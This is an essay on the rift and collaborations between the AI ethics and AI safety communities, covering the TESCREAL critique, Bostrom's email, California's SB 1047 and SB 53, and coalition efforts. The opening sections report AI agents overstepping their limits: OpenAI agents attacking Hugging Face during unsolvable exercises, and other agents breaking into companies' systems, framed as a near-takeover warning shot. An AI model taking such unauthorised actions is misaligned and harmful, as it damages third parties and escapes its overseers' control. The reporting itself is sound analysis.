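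How close the incident came to a catastrophe is much less clear. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and said it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That was her personal opinion, and there is no agreed way to measure that distance. The agents spent days on an imaginary obstacle, and most of the activity stopped when their runs ended. Futrelle, who found the report alarming, said the agents had shown no superhuman intelligence.

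After the events of 2026, it is very hard to argue that AI systems are too weak to do serious damage on their own. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. Millar (2026) reports in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that Google said its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May. Even Houser, who mocks the prophecies of doom, grants that the agents are very good at mathematics. Bender and Hanna wrote in their book that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios was thin or even nonexistent. They can still say that hacking a website is a long way from killing everyone, but the claim that the danger is only marketing no longer fits what has happened. Amodei's forecast about the internet may yet prove to be hype, and people will be able to check it by September 2027.

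### Powerful systems and responsible builders

Many critics of the word "rogue" make a different argument, which doesn't depend on the systems being weak. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on how the models behaved rather than on what managers decided may end up building OpenAI's defence for it. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Klonick (2026) had warned in July, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, that self-serving hype about the attack would steer regulators towards the wrong fixes.

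METR's report contains plenty of evidence these critics can use. People at OpenAI ran exercises that could not be solved, connected the agents to a store that let them communicate, and tested a model that the company called "highly-persistent". No employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying that the agents were capable and acted on their own. If anything, more capable agents call for stronger safeguards. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

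An ethics researcher can therefore accept that AI systems are powerful and still hold their makers responsible. Millar, who studies the ethics of robotics, for example, treats the incidents as real and blames the companies for them. Accepting that the systems are powerful would even help the ethics side in court, because a company that has spent years describing its product as dangerous would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen an accident.

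Safety researchers can hold AI developers responsible too, but most would say that lawsuits are not enough. The threat of damages makes a company more careful about accidents it expects to survive. It does not protect against an accident that leaves no one alive to sue, so people who fear such an accident want the power to stop a dangerous model before its release.

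## Are the safety agenda's roots in eugenics, as the TESCREAL critique says?

Besides calling talk of extinction a distraction, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that it comes from the same beliefs as the race to build AGI, and that those beliefs descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They call these beliefs TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the term while Torres was putting together a series on eugenics for that magazine. They published the full argument in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), which also carried the study of AI safety by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues. Contributors to that issue reviewed one another's papers, so Gebru and Torres's paper may never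 have had a hostile reviewer.

### Seven movements and one argument

The dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic retelling of the paper.

| Movement | Began | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets |
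| Singularitarianism | 1991 | AI that improves itself will soon transform the world, and people should help this happen |
| Cosmism | 2010 | People should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority |

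Gebru and Torres wanted to know which ideologies drive the AGI race. As Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains, they read the writings of its leading figures, followed reporters' investigations of who funded whom, and drew on histories of eugenics. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The same people and institutions turn up in several of the movements, and their money and ideas launched the companies now racing to build AGI.
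2. All seven movements have close ties to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. Some of the eugenicists' attitudes survive in them, including an obsession with IQ.
3. The movements promise a utopia that depends on AGI, and warn of an apocalypse if somebody builds it badly. With so much at stake, harm to people today looks like an acceptable price.
4. Companies therefore build systems that are supposed to do everything. Nobody can test such a system properly, and the costs fall mostly on marginalised people, while talk of "safety" protects the companies from blame.
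5. Researchers should give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which they can test.

The TESCREAL critique combines a historical claim about descent from eugenics, a sociological claim about overlapping members and funding, and a moral claim about what the ideas permit. People on both sides often treat evidence for or against one of these claims as if it settled the other two.

### From Galton to the Extropians

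The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He wanted people with desirable traits to have more children, and his followers also wanted to stop the "unfit" from having any. California's programme of forced sterilisation ran from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used it as a model. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within one generation, through individual choice instead of government orders.

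Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay saying that humanity could "transcend itself", and he became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

The link between transhumanism and AI safety is direct and well documented. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s, before either had founded an institute, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They did more than almost anyone to turn fear of superintelligence into a cause, so it is fair to say that AI safety grew partly out of transhumanism.

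The step from eugenics to transhumanism is weaker. Thirty years passed between Huxley's essay and the founding of the Extropy Institute, and the Extropians' use of his word does not show how much else they took from him. AI safety also has ancestors who were not transhumanists. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about giving a machine a purpose that its makers did not really want. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that the TESCREAL account "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". Torres has also added to the movement's ancestry, tracing it in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to eugenics.

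The answer also depends on what "eugenics" means. In a broad sense used in bioethics, it includes screening embryos for disease during IVF, which is routine in Britain and the United States. Transhumanists who favour genetic enhancement are certainly eugenicists in that sense, but so are many people with no connection to transhumanism. If the word means governments deciding who may have children, Gebru and Torres have not shown that today's safety researchers want this. Some objections remain even when parents choose freely. If most parents who can afford it select against deafness, deaf children may end up with fewer schools and less sympathy.

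Even if the safety agenda were proven to descend from eugenics, that would not settle whether AI is dangerous. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list from Gebru's institute, DAIR, includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Galton developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity. An auditor who checks whether a bank's refusals are correlated with race is using his idea, and its origin does not make the audit less valid. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It traces their talk of secular apocalypse to Christian theology of the early and mid twentieth century, so if a view could be refuted by its origins, the critics' view would be vulnerable too.

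Gebru and Torres's answer is that, as a result of this history, many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". That claim needs evidence about what people in the movement think today.

### Bostrom's email

The most notorious evidence is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the mid-1990s, when he was a student in London, during a discussion about offensive ways of communicating. Bostrom wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, according to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*. He went on to say, as quoted in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, that he had begun to think he would not have much success with most people by talking like that, because they would hear it as a statement of hatred,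 which he spelled out using a racial slur.

Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* reported that he had heard somebody was searching the list's archives and wanted to "get ahead" of it. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said he had apologised for it at the time, within 24 hours. He wrote that it "does not accurately represent my views, then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that he thought the sentence was true. He also posed the question of whether he supported eugenics and answered "No, not as the term is commonly understood", but said he favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening, including for some kinds of enhancement. He said that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups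 was not his field, and left that debate to others.

Some of the angriest readers were effective altruists. One, who shared the apology on their forum in *Linkpost: Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, thought it read like damage control and that the passage about genes sounded like a dog-whistle. Another wrote in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”* that they found debating race and IQ so distressing that they did not plan to join long arguments in the comments. Oxford University investigated, and in August it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

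An email that one student wrote in the 1990s is poor evidence about a community that mostly formed after 2010. Other items on the list are more recent or more public:

- Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, a founding text of the field, included "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might outbreed more intelligent ones. It also said that such a change would be too slow to matter before other technologies overtook it.
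- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people by their expected usefulness. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist whom Globaia quotes, said that a person with an IQ of 100 would lose points. The scores were low for people working on poverty or climate change and highest for those working on AI.
- *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that a conference at a Berkeley venue popular with rationalists and effective altruists had drawn a self-described "liberal eugenicist" and speakers with racist connections.

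These examples show that some influential people in and around the movement have ranked human beings by intelligence, and that others were willing to give them a platform. That matters because people in the movement want to decide what a superhuman AI should value. But quotations from prominent figures cannot establish that such views are "widespread". Nobody has surveyed safety researchers on these questions and compared them with, for example, other computer scientists or Oxford philosophers. The views could also be unrelated to the shared roots, since a group that recruits for mathematical talent might overvalue IQ without Huxley's influence.

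### The same founders, opposite demands

The sociological claim is better supported, at least for the early years. People discussed in the TESCREAL paper were central to the history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. He also invested in DeepMind, whose founders approached him at his California mansion after a 2010 conference on the singularity. Jaan Tallinn backed DeepMind too, and later Anthropic. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

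Some of the links are much looser. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy to xAI, Elon Musk's company, but a note beside the entry explains that the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. Jaiswal reports that the bundle's billionaires have contributed "tens of billions of dollars" to it. Coefficient Giving has given only a little over $4 billion to all causes since 2014, so the larger figure must include pledges or business investments.

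Movements that share founders don't necessarily share beliefs, either. The best-known reply to the critique is *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan points out that an effective altruist can easily worry about AI without believing in transhumanism or extropianism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said on a podcast in 2024 that he had never met a cosmist. Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI don't hold these views or even know about them. They claim that the ideologies drive the race anyway, presumably because founders and donors set its direction. That was plausible in 2015, but it explains less about why Microsoft, Meta and several Chinese companies have since joined in, when the hope of profit would be reason enough.

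Brennan's most serious objection is that the label groups enemies together. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres also include, thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had cited Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky denounced the attack. Andreessen wrote that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson.

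Torres calls the disagreement between effective altruists and accelerationists a family dispute. In Torres's view, they disagree about timing, because effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is, but both want to spread through space and build an enormous civilisation there. DAIR quotes Torres's judgement that the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

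Brennan partly agrees. An outsider listening to the two men would notice that neither thinks human minds are special and that both expect our descendants to settle other stars. Brennan told Religion News Service that many rationalists dislike Andreessen because their views are so similar, and that what Lutherans hate most is "a different kind of Lutheran". But Brennan also said in the interview that Andreessen expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone.

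The shared vision is real, so the label can help explain why some people discuss AI and space colonisation together. It is much less useful for predicting their policy views, since a "TESCREAList" might want to ban the largest AI models or to subsidise them. DAIR describes a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute as a "TESCREAL donation", yet the institute campaigns against the AI race that the TESCREAL ideologies supposedly drive. Torres, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

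Torres writes in an encyclopedia entry that the movement believes humanity must build AGI "as quickly as possible" while keeping it under control. That fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2000, that the singularity was a good thing and people should help make it happen, but he has spent much of the time since arguing the opposite.

In a 2023 essay, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the TESCREAL label from the left, calling it a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Hughes is a transhumanist who runs an institute that favours both new technology and social equality. The pair made their case again on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), where they discussed what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might look like. Left-wing defenders like them are a good argument against treating transhumanism as a creed for billionaires. But "conspiracy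 theory" is unfair, because Gebru and Torres rely on public writings and investments, and their argument doesn't depend on a secret plot.

### What would utopia justify?

Torres worries most about what people might find morally acceptable if they believe that paradise is possible and that only AGI can deliver it. In that case, Torres asks, "what exactly is off the table"? Gebru and Torres quote Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" might be a "small misstep for mankind" if it left humanity's long-term prospects intact. They also quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who replied to a question about present harms such as biometric surveillance that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on illegal data centres if nothing else would stop them.

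Brennan replies that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, such as whether to lie to a Nazi at the door, and almost never act on them. Longtermists who follow an argument towards a dreadful conclusion usually refuse to go on, which they call "getting off the crazy train". As for the data centres, every government with nuclear weapons weighs the risk of war against other dangers, and Brennan doubts that Torres's own moratorium could work without a threat of force.

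But Brennan also admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, that the danger lies in doing so, and that it is hard to find a principled point at which to stop following the arguments. What keeps a strong longtermist from sacrificing living people is common sense and doubt about their own reasoning, and a person could lack both. Sam Bankman-Fried is the obvious candidate. Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud and that every large movement contains people who do evil, but neither point shows that Bankman-Fried's philosophy had nothing to do with the fraud.

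Brennan's better argument is that fear of AI doesn't need longtermism. Most people who worry about AI expect it to become dangerous this century, often within their own lifetimes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who fears that AI could kill everyone within a decade, doesn't need to count people who might live in other galaxies to justify his fear. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely than climate change to kill everyone, while Torres disagrees and puts climate change first. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks that a longtermist who saw no larger threat should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

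Torres and Brennan also disagree about what would count as extinction. Torres says that even the best outcome of the AGI race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", because digital or radically altered beings would replace it. Brennan thinks that a copy of Ozy Brennan with the same memories and personality would still be Ozy Brennan, and describes Yudkowsky as one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met. Brennan's view implies that people could survive as uploaded minds. If Torres is right, those minds would only replace them, and a movement that calls itself the defender of humanity is working towards humanity's end. No experiment is likely to settle this, but only people who want such a future have to answer the question, and someone can want OpenAI's agents to stop breaking into other companies' servers without taking a side.

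### The case for smaller machines

The paper's advice to build systems for defined tasks doesn't depend on anything Galton or Huxley did. A hospital that buys a program for spotting tuberculosis on chest X-rays can test it on thousands of X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed. No such collection exists for a system meant to do anything anyone asks. Developers can test a general system for particular dangers, but only those somebody has thought of. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July 2026 and still did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face.

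Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion without relying on the history. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that AGI is too contested a goal to guide a science and makes it harder to choose better ones. One of the six traps it describes is an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a poll by AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, in which 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. This preference doesn't amount to a call to stop, but it suggests that many AI researchers could accept step 5 of the argument while rejecting step 2.

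Safety researchers who want to halt the race to build AGI have reason to agree with Gebru and Torres here. Those who want to build AGI carefully do not, and they can point out that people like general systems because one program does many jobs.

### Who uses the word now?

Hardly anyone calls themselves a TESCREAList, though Andreessen did for a while on his Twitter profile, as Torres noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). The term is mostly used by critics, and is common among AI ethics researchers and journalists who write about the beliefs of technology billionaires. Data & Society, where Torres is an affiliate, held a discussion with both authors in April 2025. The Harvard chaplain Greg Epstein covered the seven ideologies in a book about technology as a religion, and a recent documentary, *Ghost in the Machine*, also uses the idea. Some writers have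 stretched it a long way, as Neşe Devenot did in 2023 by applying it to wealthy promoters of psychedelic medicine.

There is still little academic assessment of the TESCREAL framework. Lazar called it "highly polemical" and blamed the lack of serious engagement on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the term is new, that scholars are increasingly using it, and that a movement so dangerous and "often racist" is a good reason to be upset. Torres, who co-wrote the critique, also wrote the TESCREAL entry in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*, so the entry is not an independent assessment.

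Other critics now connect AI with eugenics through what the systems do rather than who founded the companies. Anita Say Chan's *Predatory Data* compares the ways eugenicists measured and predicted people with the methods of large technology companies. Quinn (2026) reviews *Disabling Intelligences*, a book that describes AI systems as engines of discrimination. This version of the argument doesn't depend on evidence about mailing lists or donors, so it can also apply to organizations with no interest in superintelligence, such as the Dutch tax authority, which gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch citizenship.

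## When have the two communities worked together?

People have been trying to reconcile the two communities almost since they were first recognized. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested instead distinguishing people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity from people who want it to benefit society, which would put both communities on the same side. That idea did not catch on, but more practical proposals followed, and events in American politics tested some of them from 2024.

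### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that each side had good reasons to take the other's work seriously. Anyone who fears much more capable AI systems should care about the policies and collaborations set up for today's systems, because these may still be in place when the more capable ones arrive. People who work on privacy or bias could learn from the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

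Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, blamed part of the trouble on the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which mix up four questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far in the future their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The answers don't have to go together. For example, a simple credit-scoring program in use today could keep families from owning homes for generations.

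Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels make people misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about whether working on the danger now was important and could achieve anything.

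Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, went further and proposed a way to cooperate. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people who can't agree on principles agree on a particular action and leave the reasons open, as governments did when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas thought this made sense when a disagreement was unlikely to end soon and the practical problem was urgent. One of their examples was a law against tools that let governments watch and steer their citizens. An ethics researcher might support it to protect migrants from surveillance, and a longtermist might support it to prevent a government from using the same tools to impose its values forever.

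Stix and Maas drew their evidence from history. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete goals, built relationships with both American officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers had a public feud in 2003, which Stix and Maas think reduced their influence. A handful of examples can't establish a general rule, and the two acknowledged that cooperation could go wrong. An agreement may break down because nobody has worked out its limits, or it may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, people may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. Stix was well placed to see that danger because she coordinated the European expert group whose "red lines", according to Thomas Metzinger, had become mere concerns.

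Many of these invitations came from people close to the safety community. Baum ran an institute for global catastrophic risks, Prunkl worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Maas and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. They said that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit AI's present and future dangers.

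Data & Society, an AI ethics institute, put the article first on a 2024 reading list titled *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, thus claiming the word "safety" for itself. The list also included an AI Now paper in which Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe revisited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and compared it with real failures.

### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to connect the two communities' fears. Most warnings of extinction describe what she calls a decisive risk, in which one superintelligent system with the wrong goal causes a sudden catastrophe. She also describes an accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken the institutions people need to recover, until a shock that people could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Climate change is similar because no single emission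 does much damage.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars, with each problem making the next harder to repair.

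If Kasirzadeh is right, auditing a surveillance system may also reduce existential risk. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience. Showing that AI harms could lead to an irreversible collapse would require finding the point of no return, which she leaves to later research. She also wants researchers to simulate how the harms interact and to monitor them for early warnings, but nobody has yet shown that this is feasible.

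An ethics researcher may not want to connect present harms to existential risk. Kasirzadeh accepts that some present harms have no existential implications, and the Dutch parents deserved help whether or not their ruin contributed to existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini avoid this problem by proposing that people judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits.

### Four ways to deal with the other side

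Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the communities deal with their differences. The first is radical confrontation, which means trying to discredit the other side. Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper fits this description, since it traces the safety agenda to eugenics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think careful criticism can expose hidden assumptions, but that hasty blog posts and social media quarrels drive newcomers away.

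Disengagement means refusing to discuss the disagreement, often by treating it as personal drama. For example, one LessWrong reader chose to "avert my eyes" from Google's dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell.

In compartmentalized coexistence, people share a venue but don't argue about their differences. The 2018 AIES conference looks like an example, with one session on value alignment and the next on bias. A newer one may be Partnership on AI's European Steering Committee, which includes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how AI affects people and society. We can't tell from the membership list what they say to each other.

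Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, in which people set out their disagreements and work together where they can. A workshop at Stanford in November 2023 came close to this. It brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability, according to Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Shazeda Ahmed opened the workshop by presenting her study of the safety community.

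Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT then used a mathematical result from safety research to argue for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine that optimises only some of the things its owner cares about will keep sacrificing the rest for further gains on those it optimises. At Stanford, he replaced the owner's different concerns with different people, to argue that a machine that optimises for only some people would sacrifice the interests of the others.

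Suppose a website divides 12 hours of moderators' time equally among three language communities, and then a program reassigns the hours to reduce complaints. If the program counts complaints from only two of the communities, it will give them six hours each and leave the third with none. The third community loses its four hours, so it is worse off than if nobody had used the program. Members of the audience pointed out that the proof assumes the concerns are independent. If abuse in the third language also led to complaints from the other two communities, the program might leave some moderators there.

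Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a language model and proposed rules of their own. Anthropic trained one model on the rules that won enough support and another on rules its own staff had written. The two performed equally well, but the model trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Participants worried that requiring consensus would favour majorities. When discussing a similar project at Google DeepMind, they also questioned whether a company should run a democratic exercise at all.

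### Two bills in California

The sponsors of SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy and is not an AI ethics group. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores. It first worked on the kind of harm ProPublica had found in COMPAS and later took up catastrophic risk as well.

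The established AI ethics institutes did not sponsor the bill. Mozilla, which helps fund AI ethics research, warned that it would harm open-source developers. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the bill with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The blueprint treats discrimination in ordinary use as a safety problem, while the bill was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could meet one standard and fail the other.

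Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Ethics researchers often make a similar criticism, though the largest AI companies had also lobbied against the bill.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Raji, who had worked with Joy Buolamwini on auditing face-analysis programs, helped write their June 2025 report. The group recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents, and all three went into a new bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project, a safety group. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while technology trade associations opposed it.

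Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, giving the safety side its main demand. Large developers of the most advanced models must now publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a biased hiring program would not count. Two weeks later, Newsom vetoed a bill much closer to the concerns of ethics researchers, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers.

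### The fight over state AI laws

The clearest joint success was a campaign to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The bill threatened Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as well as any state law on catastrophic risks, so both communities had reason to oppose it.

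Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argued against the ban at a congressional hearing the day before the House vote. On the safety side, Encode campaigned against it, and Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. Its supporters were mainly large technology companies, investors and their allies in Washington. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Most of the credit belongs to others. State attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, as did Republican governors, children's groups and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the final move to remove it, wanted to protect a Tennessee law against copying singers' voices. The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

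Still, the episode resembled what Stix and Maas had described, in that it did not require Kak to believe AI could cause human extinction or Amodei to accept AI Now's criticism of companies like his.

### From Bannon to Prince Harry

The Future of Life Institute tried to build a much wider coalition with a short statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable and strong public support. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

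The demand for public support addressed one complaint about the pause letter, that a few experts wanted to decide everyone's future. Gebru and Bender, the letter's best-known critics, still did not sign the call for a ban, and neither did the heads of the leading AI companies. No government adopted the ban.

In March 2026 the institute followed up with a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which trade unionists and conservative Christians supported. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards for workers, civil rights, the environment and the future of humanity. The list included concerns from both communities. The bill did not become law.

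A coalition between left and right does not necessarily unite AI ethics and AI safety. A union may oppose automation, and a church may object to chatbots that pose as friends, even if nobody in either organisation has read a paper from FAccT or LessWrong. These alliances show that worry about AI has spread far beyond both communities, but they are weak evidence that the researchers themselves have reconciled.

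### An association for both

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was designed to bring researchers from both sides together. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation whose director sits on the association's council, traces its origins to the period after the Bletchley summit, when efforts at international cooperation were stalling. Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The association now has more than 2,000 members.

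Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", is on the council. In 2023 she publicly criticised the pause letter, which Russell had signed. Gaia Marcus and Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental impact of AI, are also members. Their membership shows that researchers with strong records in AI ethics are willing to help run an organisation with "safe" in its name, though it doesn't mean that they now fear extinction. At the second conference, in February 2026, researchers from DFKI, the German research centre for AI, ran a workshop on working across disciplines.

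Other people have roles on both sides. Raji advises Canada's AI safety institute, and Kasirzadeh, who writes about existential risk, sits on the steering committee of FAccT.

Audits are one of the most promising subjects for joint work, because both communities need companies to give outsiders access. In 2024 Marius Hobbhahn, David Krueger, Max Tegmark and other safety researchers published a paper at FAccT on the access auditors need. They argued that auditors may also need to examine a model's internals and the records of how the company built it, because sending the model questions and reading its answers isn't enough, whether the aim is to find racial bias or dangerous abilities.

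Transparency would help outsiders decide what to investigate. At the Stanford workshop, Rishi Bommasani presented an index that scored AI developers on 100 indicators, from the labour behind a model's training data to the effects of its use. No developer disclosed how its main model was affecting people, so neither community could easily check a company's claims about harm.

Shalaleh Rismani proposed evaluating AI systems with System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Evaluators decide which losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and then look for actions that could lead to a loss. The steps are the same whether the loss is a family losing its home or an AI agent attacking another company's servers. But evaluators have to know in advance which losses matter, which is difficult for a chatbot that people can use for almost anything.

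### The case against bridging

In a 2023 essay, Emily Bender rejected the idea that there is a rift to heal, objecting to the word "schism" because it suggests that the two groups were once a single field. If she and Alex Hanna are right that doomers and boosters tell the same false story, an ethics researcher who signs a letter with doomers makes that story more respectable and gains little in return.

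The word "safety" can also favour one community over the other. When Kamala Harris said in London that policy should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", many people were pleased that she had mentioned present harms. Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, pointed out in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that Harris had still tied policy firmly to "safe AI". Chen had reason to be wary. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias.

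Some safety advocates have the opposite fear, that a broader agenda will draw attention away from the danger they care about most. Eliezer Yudkowsky started using the term "AI notkilleveryoneism" because he thought "AI safety" had come to mean almost anything. If "AI safety" covers every fault, a company can make its chatbot more polite, call that safety work, and keep building systems it may be unable to control.

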